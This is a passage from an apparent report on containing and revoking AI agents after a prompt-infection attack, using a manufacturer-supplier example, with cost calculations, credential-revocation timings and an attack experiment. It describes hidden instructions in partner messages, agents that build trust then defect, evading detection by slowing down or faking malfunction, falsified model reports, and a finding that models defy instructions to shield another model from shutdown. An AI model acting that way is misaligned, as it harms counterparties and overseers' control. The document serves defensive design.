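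The comparison with a fishing community is limited because a penalty on an agent deters no one unless it reaches the agent's operator. A small fine works on a fisher who remembers it and has to face the same neighbours next season. Graduated sanctions should therefore work best where firms share rules, as in a marketplace, and where the operator wants the relationship to last.

Johnson adapts Ostrom's idea to a knowledge base that many agents write and review together. The sanctions run from warnings through rate limits and loss of privileges to a ban. Violations carry different weights, so an agent that abuses the system reaches the harsher sanctions faster than one that submits poor content. Agents and operators can look up their standing at any time, and ignorance of it is no defence. At the higher levels, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, repair it and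 bring it back. This gives attentive operators a reason to act early, and if they don't, the limits still contain some of the damage.

Quarantine is separate from this ladder. Johnson reserves it for agents that seem broken rather than hostile. Random errors suggest a malfunction, whereas systematic bias related to the quality of the material suggests intent. A quarantined agent's votes carry less weight and its contributions go into a low-priority queue, but the quarantine does not count as a violation. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, it moves to the ordinary ladder. This is milder than the manufacturer's quarantine because the agent keeps taking part. It protects honest operators with faulty software, but a hostile operator could make its agent produce random errors to get the same treatment until the time limit expires.

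Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven types, including honest agents, malicious ones, broken ones and agents that built up trust before exploiting it. Honest agents made up 40% of the population in one scenario and 25% in a harsher one. Johnson ran each configuration 30 times, for 500 rounds with two new entries per round. No agent accumulated enough violations within a 50-round window to receive even the lowest formal sanction, so removing the sanctions changed nothing. The proportion of accepted entries that met the quality standard stayed at 82.6% in the first scenario and 80.7% in the second.

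The results also include a rate of wrongful sanctions, but it cannot show how often the ladder would punish an innocent agent. By this measure, 3.3% of honest and broken agents in the first scenario and 6.8% in the second received a sanction at the second level or above. That contradicts the finding that no agent reached the first level, and the same percentages appear in the runs without sanctions.

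Giving more weight to the votes of agents with good records did raise the proportion of good entries, by 3.2 percentage points in the first scenario and 6.9 in the second. Johnson suggests that this weighting may have neutralised bad agents before they incurred sanctions, or that the sanction thresholds may have been too lenient. If the first explanation is right, a small automatic loss of influence can achieve much of what a formal penalty would. But the simulated agents were simple programs rather than language models, and the manufacturer cannot weight a purchase order as it would a vote. The simulation supports reputation weighting in a shared knowledge base, but the case for the sanctions still rests on experience with people.

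### Status labels, narrower authority and written policies

A restriction has to cover every system that deals with the agent. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent stops reading the supplier's messages but its warehouse agent does not, the malicious passage can still get in through the warehouse agent. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting agents' condition that includes five governance states.

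| State | Meaning | Nearest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No governance restriction | None |
| Sandboxed | Reduced permissions | Narrower permissions |
| Quarantined | Isolation after anomalous behaviour | Quarantine |
| Under review | Suspension until an operator has reviewed the agent | Suspension |
| Policy violation | An attempt at a forbidden action | None in itself |

These states are not successive levels of restriction. An agent can enter one without first passing through another, and "policy violation" describes what an agent did rather than what anyone has done about it. Each agent has only one governance state at a time, so the label cannot show that an agent is both working with reduced permissions and waiting for a review.

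The agent itself, an operator or a guardrail (a program that checks agents' conduct) can set the state. A label from an operator or a guardrail overrides what the agent reports about itself, which matters because a compromised agent may report that it is normal. A label isolates an agent only if other software reads it and stops sending the agent work. The status server, which collects and distributes the labels, covers only one organisation's deployment or part of it. The manufacturer could use it to warn its own agents about the supplier's agents, but the warning would not reach the haulage company. Gosmar and colleagues offer the protocol as a draft for discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it.

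Another option is to reduce an agent's authority without revoking it entirely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. A machine-readable legal instrument would govern the agent, and software would check the agent's conduct against it while the agent runs. The paper argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow it to be revoked.

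In a system with both kinds of measure, whoever controls the instrument could respond to the infected price list by narrowing the scope of the supplier's agent, so that it could still confirm deliveries but no longer had authority to send price lists. Revocation would end its authority to do either, and would affect customers who had no trouble with the agent. Narrowing is therefore better when the fault lies in one function. It is a poor response when someone else has taken control of the agent, because the intruder could misuse any authority that remains. The proposal also depends on registration. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question.

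A company can make many of these decisions before anything goes wrong. The counterparty engagement policy that Reid and colleagues recommend for open environments sets exposure limits and withdrawal conditions in advance. They give anomalous behaviour as an example of a reason to withdraw, but leave the details to each company. The manufacturer's policy might look like this, with invented figures:

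| Counterparty | Exposure limit | Check | Reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown agent | Price enquiries only, ten an hour | None | Any text that looks like an instruction |
| New supplier with a credential | $5,000 an order and $20,000 a day | Proof of who runs the agent | An instruction in a message, or an order that the supplier disowns |
| Established supplier | $50,000 an order | The same proof, plus human approval above $20,000 | Confirmed harm, or no reply to a notice within a day |

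Software can apply such a policy at once, even when an incident begins overnight. Staff also don't have to invent limits under pressure, when they might overreact or be too lenient with a familiar supplier. However, because the limits rise with a good record, the policy is vulnerable to what Reid and colleagues describe as "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. A patient attacker could trade honestly until it qualified for the $50,000 limit, so even the established supplier needs a limit that the manufacturer could afford to lose.

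### Comparing the costs

The standard of proof in the previous section tests whether one measure is better than doing nothing. To choose among several, the manufacturer can compare their expected values. Suppose that an unrestricted transaction with the supplier's agent is worth $2 to the manufacturer and that a harmful one costs $20,000. A cap on transaction value reduces the loss to $5,000 but keeps only $1.60 of the value. Human approval costs $1.20 for each transaction and stops 90% of the harm. Severance yields nothing and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that a transaction is harmful, the expected values are:

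| Measure | Value before harm | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $2.00 | $20,000*p* | 2 − 20,000*p* |
| Cap | $1.60 | $5,000*p* | 1.60 − 5,000*p* |
| Human approval | $0.80 | $2,000*p* | 0.80 − 2,000*p* |
| Severance | $0 | $0 | 0 |

With no chance of harm, the unrestricted transaction is clearly best. As *p* rises, its expected value falls fastest, and the cap overtakes it when the two are equal:

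*2 − 20,000p = 1.60 − 5,000p*

*p = 0.40 / 15,000 ≈ 0.0027%*

The same method gives the point at which human approval overtakes the cap:

*1.60 − 5,000p = 0.80 − 2,000p*

*p = 0.80 / 3,000 ≈ 0.027%*

Finally, approval is worth no more than severance when:

*0.80 − 2,000p = 0*

*p = 0.80 / 2,000 = 0.04%*

The manufacturer should therefore leave the agent unrestricted if fewer than about one transaction in 37,500 is harmful. It should use the cap between that rate and about one in 3,750, and human approval from there up to one in 2,500. Above that, it should end the dealings. Ending them makes sense at such a low probability of harm because the profit on each transaction is tiny compared with the possible loss. If a supplier's orders were worth $200 each, the manufacturer should tolerate a much higher probability before ending the dealings.

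The manufacturer could also combine the cap with human approval, which none of the four options does. The combination keeps $0.40 of value. If reviewers still stop 90% of the harm, the expected loss falls to 10% of $5,000*p*, giving an expected value of *0.40 − 500p*. This is better than approval alone whenever *p* is above about 0.027%, and approval alone is never the best of the five choices. The combination's expected value stays positive until *p* reaches 0.08%, so severance becomes best only at twice the earlier probability. A company should check combinations of mild measures before it concludes that it needs a severe one.

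Most companies do not know the risk precisely enough to apply these thresholds. If every transaction carries the same independent risk *p*, and *n* of them pass without harm, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that *p* is below about *3/n*. It would need about 112,500 harmless transactions to show that *p* is below 0.0027%, and 7,500 to show that it is below 0.04%. A new supplier has no such record, and an old supplier's record becomes much less useful when the supplier changes the model inside its agent. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing between two similarly strict measures.

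### Correlated and irreversible harm

The calculation assumes that each transaction is a separate risk and that the manufacturer can recover any loss from later profits. Suppose the manufacturer handles 1,000 capped transactions a day and *p* is 0.01%. It expects to make $1.10 on each, or $1,100 a day. If the harms are independent, about one transaction goes wrong every ten days and costs $5,000, which the manufacturer can easily absorb.

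Now suppose that all the agents share a flaw that makes every transaction harmful on one day in 10,000. Each transaction still has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and the average profit is still $1,100 a day, but the bad day costs $5 million. A manufacturer with $3 million in reserve would go bankrupt and never earn the later profits that the average includes. Reid and colleagues identify several ways in which agents could fail together. For example, agents built on the same model can share blind spots, and independent agents can react to the same signal at the same moment. The manufacturer therefore needs to limit its total exposure to agents that could fail together, in addition to capping each transaction.

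If harms share a cause rather than occurring independently, the next message is far more likely to be infected after one infected price list, so the manufacturer should quarantine the supplier's messages immediately instead of continuing to use the old estimate of *p*. Human reviewers' mistakes can also be correlated. Reviewers who stop 90% of harmful transactions might miss one particular trick every time, rather than a random tenth of harmful transactions. The 90% figure no longer applies once an attacker discovers that trick and uses it repeatedly.

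When harm could be irreversible, a short hold has a value that the calculation omits, because it lets the manufacturer learn more before taking a step it cannot undo. The manufacturer can recover $20,000 from later sales, but it cannot make a design confidential again once a competitor has read it. It may not even be able to put a reliable price on that loss, which depends on who receives the design next. The chance to learn more is a strong reason for clearance periods and temporary quarantines, but a weaker one for severance. Severance can itself do irreversible harm, for example if the supplier goes out of business and nobody else makes the part.

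### Distrust by default or presumed access

The calculation also needs an initial estimate of *p* for an agent that has done nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues advise companies in open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it first appears. A company would authenticate and check every request, and its agents would decline dealings outside trusted infrastructure. Good conduct is weak evidence there because a hostile agent can easily imitate it. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive adversarial agent reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and debates differ from commerce, but both results suggest that agents are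 poor at recognising deception.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) start from the interests of the user whose agent a website turns away. They argue that platforms often treat such agents as malicious bots, sometimes in secret, even when the user is entitled to use the service. They propose three principles.

Under the first principle, *delegation*, someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a user's freely chosen browser and to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. One objection is that platforms can forbid subscribers to lend their accounts to friends, so they should be able to forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent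 is not a lost customer. This reply addresses concerns about revenue but not about harm. An agent can also behave very differently from a browser. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user.

The second principle, *transparency*, applies to both sides. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, while agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. If a person could use the service anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. The third principle, *proportional restriction*, allows a platform to limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. The evidence can come from past incidents or from tests that reveal a credible way for that class of agent to cause harm. The restriction must then pass three tests:

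- It must be well suited to reducing the risk.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
- Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

Fraud, server load, safety, other people's privacy and unlawful conduct can justify a restriction. Speculation about what might go wrong cannot justify one, and neither can a platform's wish to protect its competitive position or keep users' data locked in. Pattison and colleagues think protecting advertising revenue may also be illegitimate, since users can already block advertisements. These are proposals for what the rules should be, and existing law often gives platforms more freedom to refuse access.

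Pattison and colleagues test their principles on a case from Wikipedia. In March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, began writing and editing articles. Volunteers quickly noticed it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues call the agent relatively well-behaved but consider the ban fully compatible with their principles. They point out that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review articles, and accept that some online spaces may need to keep agents out.

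The ban is harder to reconcile with the second test than Pattison and colleagues suggest. Wikipedia could perhaps have limited the agent to a few edits a day or required a volunteer to approve each one, and they do not compare the ban with these options. Approval would have used up the volunteers' time, which was the resource at risk, so there is a reasonable case for the ban. But that case depends mainly on what many agents might do rather than on what this one did. If the expected number of agents is enough to justify a ban, a large platform could exclude almost any agent on the same grounds. The principle needs a clearer account of how much evidence such a prediction requires.

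The dispute narrows if a company decides separately whether to admit an agent and whether to trust what it sends. A platform can let a user's agent in and still check every message for hidden instructions. Pattison and colleagues would also let it refuse agents that do not identify themselves. They answer the objection that autonomous agents are dangerous by defending access only for agents that have authenticated credentials and stay within the authority their users gave them. The main disagreement is therefore about an identified, authorised agent with no record. Reid and colleagues would allow a company to decline it as a precaution, while Pattison and colleagues would ask for evidence about agents of that kind. Demonstrations of prompt infection are such evidence, and they justify a low transaction cap or a fixed message format. They would rarely justify refusing the agent altogether,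 because those milder measures deal with much of the risk.

The two groups also have different situations in mind. Pattison and colleagues write mainly about large platforms whose users have few alternatives, while Reid and colleagues write for organisations that send their own agents to deal with strangers. A manufacturer has no general duty to buy from an unknown agent, so it can sensibly start from distrust. A platform that millions of people depend on should allow their authorised agents access by default, because refusing them does much more harm to people who have done nothing wrong.

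After a harmful deployment, the presumption in favour of access weakens, but only for the agents the evidence concerns. The calculation should also include the losses of the users behind those agents. In the earlier example, suppose each transaction is worth another $3 to the user on the other side and human approval preserves all of that value. The expected value of approval is then *3.80 − 2,000p*, and severance is better than approval only when *p* exceeds 0.19%, compared with 0.04% when the manufacturer counts only its own interests.

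## Putting the restriction into effect

If the manufacturer decides to suspend the supplier's agent, the suspension takes effect only when software refuses the agent's messages, logins or payments. The manufacturer runs some of that software, but a marketplace, the issuer of the agent's credential and a bank may run the rest. Each of these parties can block only some of the agent's dealings, so the manufacturer usually has to act in more than one place.

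### Where a block can take effect

| Point | Who controls it | What a block does there | How the agent could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to one's own agents | The manufacturer | Its agents decline to deal with the supplier's agent | A malicious message overrides the instruction, or a sub-agent never receives it |
| Gateway | The manufacturer | Software refuses the agent's messages before any agent reads them | The harmful text arrives through a haulier, a shared tool or a stolen account |
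| Platform or marketplace | The platform's owner | The agent loses access to every member there | The two firms' agents meet elsewhere |
| Issuer of credentials | The supplier, or a company that issues credentials for others | Everyone who checks the credential refuses it | Some receivers do not check, or rely on old information |
| Directory of agents | The directory's owner | Other agents can no longer look it up | It contacts them first, or they have saved its address |
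| Payment network | Banks and card companies | The agent's payments fail | It pays another way, or does harm that involves no payment |

A *gateway* is a checkpoint that outside messages must pass before they reach a company's own agents or databases. The manufacturer can change its gateway's rules within minutes and without anyone else's consent, so this is usually the best place to start. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) describes a gateway that makes five checks in turn. It verifies the issuer's signature on the agent's credential, compares the agent's level of vetting with the company's minimum, applies the company's policy, checks the context (such as how much the agent has already spent) and confirms that the issuer has not revoked the credential. A request must pass all five. The manufacturer can suspend the supplier's agent by adding a rule to the policy. The paper is an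 internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted it.

The gateway can enforce a rule against the supplier's agent only if it can recognise that agent. An agent can easily put a false name in a request, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) points out that internet addresses change and that several users may share one. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, uses signatures instead. An operator publishes a public key at its own web address, and its agents sign each request with the matching private key. The receiving website fetches the public key and checks the signature, so an impostor without the private key cannot pass for the supplier. But a suspended agent could stop signing its requests, so the block works only if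 unsigned requests get less access than signed ones. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests rate limits for agents that present no identification.

The gateway also misses harmful text that the haulier's agent passes on, because the haulier's delivery notice carries a valid signature. The manufacturer therefore has to check the content of messages from firms in good standing too.

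If an attack is spreading from agent to agent and no one can tell which ones carry it, the manufacturer may have to stop all of them at once. Chan and colleagues propose *agent channels*, in which a company gives agents their own interface, separate from the website that people use. The company could close this interface during an emergency while people continue to place orders. However, an agent may be able to use the human website instead. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents could soon learn to do this, and that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, are unreliable. They suggest that a service could also look for visitors who act faster than people can, and watch them more closely or limit what they can do. An agent could slow down to avoid detection, but this would also reduce the damage it could do in a given time.

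A marketplace can ban the supplier's agent from dealing with any member, whereas the manufacturer's gateway protects only the manufacturer. However, the manufacturer has to persuade the marketplace's owner to act, and the ban does not cover email or direct connections between the two firms.

Removing the supplier's agent from a directory prevents other agents from finding it there, but it can still find them, and agents that have dealt with it before may have kept its address. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would require directories to accept entries only from parties with valid credentials, and recommends that agents treat every address they find in a directory as untrusted until they have verified it. If receivers follow this advice, the directory matters less than the credential. The framework was also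 an internet draft, which expired in September 2026.

Banks and card companies can refuse an agent's payments if they can tell that an agent started them, as Mastercard's Agent Pay allows. This is useful when the agent does not depend on a user's login because, as Sharif notes, ending the user's session would not stop such an agent in the middle of an unauthorised payment. The manufacturer can also ask its own bank to hold payments to the supplier. But neither step would prevent the theft of a confidential design, and an agent that cannot use a card may still be able to order on credit.

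### Local blocks and revocation

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends products and media to its user across many online services. It malfunctions, filling discussion forums with spam and overloading services with faulty requests. The services notice and block it. Because the agent presents the same identifier everywhere, they can also notify the company that runs it. After receiving several reports about the same agent, the company investigates and may shut it down.

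Without a common identifier, a service could still cancel the access token it had issued to the agent, and perhaps block its internet address, but the agent could still go to services it had not used before. The identifier alone does not prevent this, because each service's block covers only that service. New services remain exposed until the operator acts, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the operator may not respond.

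Revoking an agent's credential can protect even services that have never dealt with the agent, as long as they check the credential. In Clawdentity, a small project that provides identities for agents, the receiving company can immediately remove an agent from the list of parties its own gateway trusts, but only the agent's owner or an administrator can revoke the agent's identity at the central registry that all the gateways consult. The project's documentation, *Revocation Model*, therefore recommends that the receiver block the agent locally at once and that the sender's side then revoke its identity.

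The gateway returns error code 401 if the agent's identity is invalid, expired or revoked, and 403 if the identity is valid but the gateway has no agreement to deal with the agent. The supplier's staff can tell from the code whether to ask the issuer for a new credential or talk to the manufacturer.

How much protection revocation offers depends heavily on who issues the credential. In the arrangements Sharif describes, an agent can sign its own credential, a company can issue credentials to its own agents, several companies can recognise one another's issuers, or a public service can issue credentials to anyone. A careful supplier that issues its own agents' credentials will revoke a faulty agent's credential quickly, but a hostile one has no reason to. If it refuses, other firms would have to stop trusting the supplier as an issuer, which would cut off all its agents. An independent issuer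 could revoke one agent's credential against the supplier's wishes, but it could also exclude an innocent firm from many markets at once.

A revocation can damage a firm's reputation as well as its trade. Each entry in Clawdentity's revocation list can include a reason of up to 280 characters, which any gateway that fetches the list can read. If the reason given for revoking the supplier's credential is "prompt infection", the companies running those gateways will learn of the accusation, even if an intruder planted the prompt. A neutral entry such as "under investigation" would be fairer until the cause is clear.

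For the same reason, an issuer should often suspend a credential before revoking it. King and colleagues treat revocation as permanent, so an agent whose credential is revoked has to apply for a new one. A suspended credential can be restored with its original expiry date. King and colleagues recommend that the issuer's replies distinguish suspension from revocation, so that receivers can hold a suspended agent's orders and reject a revoked agent's orders.

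### How long a revoked credential keeps working

An agent can carry on after a revocation if receivers don't learn of it. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, each of which makes 60 requests a minute. Every credential lasts 24 hours, and the issuer revokes all of them just after issuing them. If nobody checks for revocation, the number of requests that receivers accept is the number of agents multiplied by the request rate and the time remaining:

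*100 × 60 × 1,440 minutes = 8.64 million*

If credentials last five minutes, the agents can make only *100 × 60 × 5 = 30,000* requests. Short lifetimes limit the damage even when receivers never check with the issuer. King and colleagues recommend lifetimes of hours or days for credentials that identify an agent, and minutes to hours for tokens that give it access to a particular service.

The table compares several policies for the same 100 agents. Each figure is a worst case, measured from when the issuer publishes the revocation.

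| Credential lifetime | What receivers do | Longest time accepted | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Never check for revocation | 24 hours | 8,640,000 |
| 24 hours | Fetch the revocation list every hour | 1 hour | 360,000 |
| 24 hours | Fetch the list every five minutes | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| 24 hours | Never check, but accept only ten requests an hour from each agent | 24 hours | 24,000 |
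| 5 minutes | Never check for revocation | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| 5 minutes | Never check, and allow clocks to differ by five minutes | 10 minutes | 60,000 |

Clawdentity's gateways fetch the revocation list every five minutes by default, so a 24-hour credential carries the same exposure as a five-minute one. A rate limit leaves slightly less exposure than either, and the receiver can impose it without the issuer's help. The last row shows the effect of tolerating small differences between computers' clocks, which King and colleagues recommend, giving five minutes as an example. That allowance barely extends the life of a 24-hour credential but doubles that of a five-minute one.

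Renewal can entirely undo the benefit of short-lived credentials. An agent with a five-minute credential has to obtain a new one several times an hour, usually without human involvement, and can continue indefinitely if the issuer keeps renewing it automatically. Whoever decides on a revocation must therefore stop the renewals as well. Renewing early also lengthens the time an agent can keep operating after a revocation. King and colleagues suggest renewal after 50–75% of a credential's lifetime. An agent that renews its 24-hour credential after 12 hours always has between 12 and 24 hours left, or 18 on average. A revocation at a random moment would then leave it time for about 6.48 million requests, compared with 4.32 million if it had waited until expiry to renew.

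Receivers also need a rule for when they cannot reach the issuer. They can *fail open*, accepting the credential until they can check it, or *fail closed*, refusing it. King and colleagues suggest failing closed when the stakes are high, and accepting the credential but recording it for later review when they are low. An attacker who disables the issuer's service can keep using a revoked credential if receivers fail open, or stop honest agents from trading if they fail closed. The manufacturer could combine the rules by letting agents ask for prices during an outage but refusing their orders.

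### One revocation from issuer to sub-agent

Suppose the supplier agrees that its purchasing agent is at fault, and the agent's 24-hour credential runs until 09:00 the next day. The revocation might spread like this:

- At 10:00, the supplier's staff ask the issuer to revoke the credential.
- At 10:01, the issuer adds it to a signed list.
- At 10:04, the manufacturer's gateway fetches the list and starts refusing the agent.
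- At 10:50, a wholesaler that fetches the list every hour does the same.
- At 09:00 the next day, a retailer that never fetches the list refuses the agent because its credential has expired.

The issuer could alert the wholesaler sooner by sending it a notice of the revocation. Sharif recommends that issuers in high-risk settings send urgent notices to subscribers and also keep a list that anyone can check. Anyone who hasn't subscribed would have to check the list to learn of a revocation.

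Even the manufacturer may still be accepting the agent's requests at 10:04. In King and colleagues' design, when an agent crosses from one company's systems to another's, a gateway exchanges its original token for one that works on the receiving side. If the purchasing agent obtained a one-hour token at 09:50, the manufacturer's order system might accept it until 10:50, even though the gateway has already been notified of the revocation. King and colleagues avoid this by placing status checks at both the gateway and the receiving system.

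Sub-agents are harder to stop. Suppose the supplier authorised its purchasing agent to place orders of up to $50,000, the purchasing agent authorised a second agent to place orders of up to $5,000, and the second agent asked a third to confirm deliveries. Under Sharif's proposal, each agent signs a statement of the authority it passes on, and that authority must not exceed its own. The third agent presents these statements, called a *delegation chain*, with its request, and the manufacturer uses them to trace the request back to the supplier.

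Revoking the purchasing agent's credential does not by itself invalidate the delivery agent's. Sharif wants issuers to be able to revoke one agent without affecting others, which protects agents that have done nothing wrong. The manufacturer therefore has to check the status of every agent in the chain. If it checks only the agent that sent the request, the delivery agent can keep using authority that came from the revoked purchasing agent.

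*Cascading revocation* solves this by ending all authority that passed through the revoked agent. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design but reports no experiments, identifies the lack of cascading revocation as one reason delegation is open to abuse. The cascade should cancel the delegated authority but leave the sub-agents' own credentials alone. If the delivery agent also works for a dozen other suppliers, it must stop acting for this one but still be able to serve the others.

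Limiting the length of the delegation chain does not by itself keep the number of sub-agents low. Sharif recommends a default maximum of five steps, but if each agent can appoint three others, five steps can produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sub-agents. The supplier also needs to limit the total number of sub-agents and keep a record of which agents exist.

Chan and colleagues suggest that each sub-agent's identifier should link to the agent that created it. In one of their examples, a user's agent sets up sub-agents with several AI companies and directs them to make scam calls. Investigators could follow the links from any one call to the original agent and its user. But a user can break the link by copying one agent's instructions into another by hand, or can run agents without identifiers on a private machine. Cascading revocation would miss the agents in both cases, so the manufacturer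 still needs limits on agents whose origin it cannot establish.

All of this assumes that agents have credentials and that receivers check them. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% did not verify identity cryptographically, sign messages or protect against the reuse of old ones. Sharif works for a security company and ran the survey himself. But even a large error in his figure would leave most of these servers unprotected, so for now, blocking an agent locally will usually do more than revoking its credentials.

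### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a system of this kind and measured how well it stopped attacks. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for tasks such as student admissions and financial aid. Each organisation issued credentials to its own agents and recognised the other seven as issuers. Software outside the agents' language models checked requests and could refuse them.

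The system has five layers. Four can block a request, and the fifth keeps a signed log. Nguyen and Husain started with no protection and added the blocking layers one at a time. They tried 14 kinds of attack, including stolen certificates, replaced models, hidden instructions and a compromised partner. For each kind, they planned 75 trials, with five wordings tried three times on each of five language models.

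| Newest layer | What it checks | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so any refusal comes from the model | 43% |
| Identity | The agent has signed the request with its key | 49% |
| Trust | A recognised issuer vouches for the agent, and its certificate is current and not revoked | 61% |
| Attestation | The model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) match the approved versions | 76% |
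| Policy | Each use of a database obeys rules on writing, repeated transactions and bulk reading | 84% |

The system interfered little with legitimate work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without protection and 92% with full protection. The checks added about 174 millionths of a second to each request, far less than a language model takes to answer.

In the most relevant attack, a partner organisation shared material containing a hidden instruction, much like the infected price list. Without protection, the agents resisted 37% of these attempts. The figure rose to 93% once the trust layer refused all contact with the partner. The other 7% came from five trials, and in four of them no judge had returned a verdict. The next round added the attestation layer, and the system stopped every attempt. This is good evidence that a gateway will enforce a revocation it has received.

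The experiment did not test whether news of a revocation would arrive in time. All eight organisations ran inside one computer process, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute revocations between separate companies. They also tested only the revocation of a whole partner, so the results do not show how well the system would single out one faulty agent.

The four blocking layers did little to stop hidden instructions from a party in good standing. The system stopped 52% of these attacks with all four layers and 51% with none. A valid signature shows who sent a price list, but the list may still contain hidden instructions. The manufacturer needs another defence, such as a fixed message format, until it blocks the supplier.

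The attestation layer could help the manufacturer restrict a particular model version. In the released version of Nguyen and Husain's software, an agent can report which model it is running, and the receiver compares this with the model the agent's issuer has approved. In the simulation, similar checks stopped every attempt to replace a model secretly. However, the report comes from the machine that runs the agent, so an operator who controls that machine can falsify it. The method is therefore much better at catching unauthorised changes within an honest firm than false reports from a hostile one.

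Judging was a weak point of the tests because a model could assess its own conduct. Five language models decided by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped, and four of them were also being tested. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but they could all have made the same mistake. This problem matters most for attacks such as hidden instructions, where success depends on how an agent behaved, and less where the software refused the request before the agent read it.

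There are other reasons to treat the overall figures with caution. The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations. For three of the 14 attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the unprotected system and the layer that should stop the attack, and inferred the other values. For the remaining 11, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Empty replies from the models may also have distorted the early rounds. Each total is a simple average over the chosen attacks, so a company that mainly faces hidden instructions can expect far less than 84% protection.

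### Relying on one's own agents

The manufacturer could also tell its purchasing agent not to deal with the supplier. This takes one sentence and can cover cases that a gateway would miss. If a haulier's message quotes the supplier's price list, the gateway detects only the haulier's name, but the purchasing agent may recognise the source. But the agent might misunderstand the instruction or forget it during a long task, and the malicious passage may contain an order to ignore it.

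Developers have written general rules for such encounters. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions from people and agents it does not work for as information, not orders. It should extend reasonable good faith to other agents it works with, but stay guarded, adjust to how they behave and refuse to join in wrongdoing. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, gives no authority by default to instructions in documents, web pages or tool output. Under either set of rules, the purchasing agent should read the supplier's list for its prices and disregard the order to forward rivals' quotes.

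These rules help with harmful messages from anyone, including firms that the manufacturer has not yet identified as a danger. But the manufacturer still has to specify which firms to avoid, which dealings to stop and for how long. The rules also describe how the developers intend their models to behave, and models don't always behave as intended. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, two of the five models stopped none of the hidden-instruction attacks, while another stopped 93%. The models were small or old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may do better, but a company that changes the model inside its agents could still lose protection without noticing.

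An agent may also be reluctant to act against another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses found that models may defy instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown. The finding may not apply to refusing a supplier's messages, which is much milder than shutting down its agent. It is still a reason not to make one agent solely responsible for reporting or excluding another.

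The manufacturer should therefore put the block in the gateway and use the instruction as a backup. It should also remove the supplier's address and any stored passwords from its agents' tools. Sub-agents need the same changes, since they may have copied the old settings when they started. The manufacturer can then send a harmless test message under the supplier's identity to check whether any of its agents still accept it.

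### Unfinished business

A block can take effect in the middle of a transaction. Suppose that on the day of the suspension, the manufacturer owes the supplier $12,000 for parts that have arrived and has paid $8,000 for parts that haven't arrived yet. The two firms' agents have also agreed on a $5,000 order that will take effect the next morning unless someone cancels it.

The manufacturer still owes the $12,000 despite the suspension. Its staff should pay it by hand, after confirming the bank details with someone they know at the supplier, because whoever tampered with the price list may also have changed the account number. They also need to ask for delivery of the prepaid parts or a refund. A gateway that rejects everything from the supplier would reject the delivery notice, so staff might not know when to expect the parts. The manufacturer could let such notices through in a fixed format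 or ask for them by telephone.

The clearance period for the $5,000 order keeps running after the gateway blocks the supplier. If the order system approves any order that no one objects to in time, the suspended agent still gets its order the next morning. The manufacturer should therefore set its systems to freeze all pending deals when it suspends a counterparty. If the contract does not allow a freeze, staff have to decide on each deal before its deadline.

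A block stops further access to shared data but does not remove what the supplier already has. The manufacturer can cancel the supplier's access to shared folders, list the files that the supplier's agent opened and ask the supplier to delete them. Chan and colleagues discuss certifying that an agent follows a procedure for deleting sensitive information after use. Such a certificate may give some reassurance if the supplier is honest, but it cannot show that nobody made another copy.

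The manufacturer also has to examine its own systems, because its purchasing agent may have saved the malicious passage in its memory or copied it into a shared document. If so, the instruction could take effect again weeks after the gateway blocked the supplier. The manufacturer should isolate these copies and keep one as evidence where no agent can read it.

A *rollback* reverses an agent's actions or restores a system to an earlier state. If the infected list arrived on Tuesday and the manufacturer restored its order database to Monday's copy, it would remove the false orders, but also any genuine orders that other suppliers had accepted on Tuesday. Those suppliers' records would not change, and some suppliers might already have begun work. Reversing the affected orders one at a time takes longer but causes less confusion. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a communication channel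 could also roll back messages, withdrawing copies of a self-spreading attack before more agents read them.

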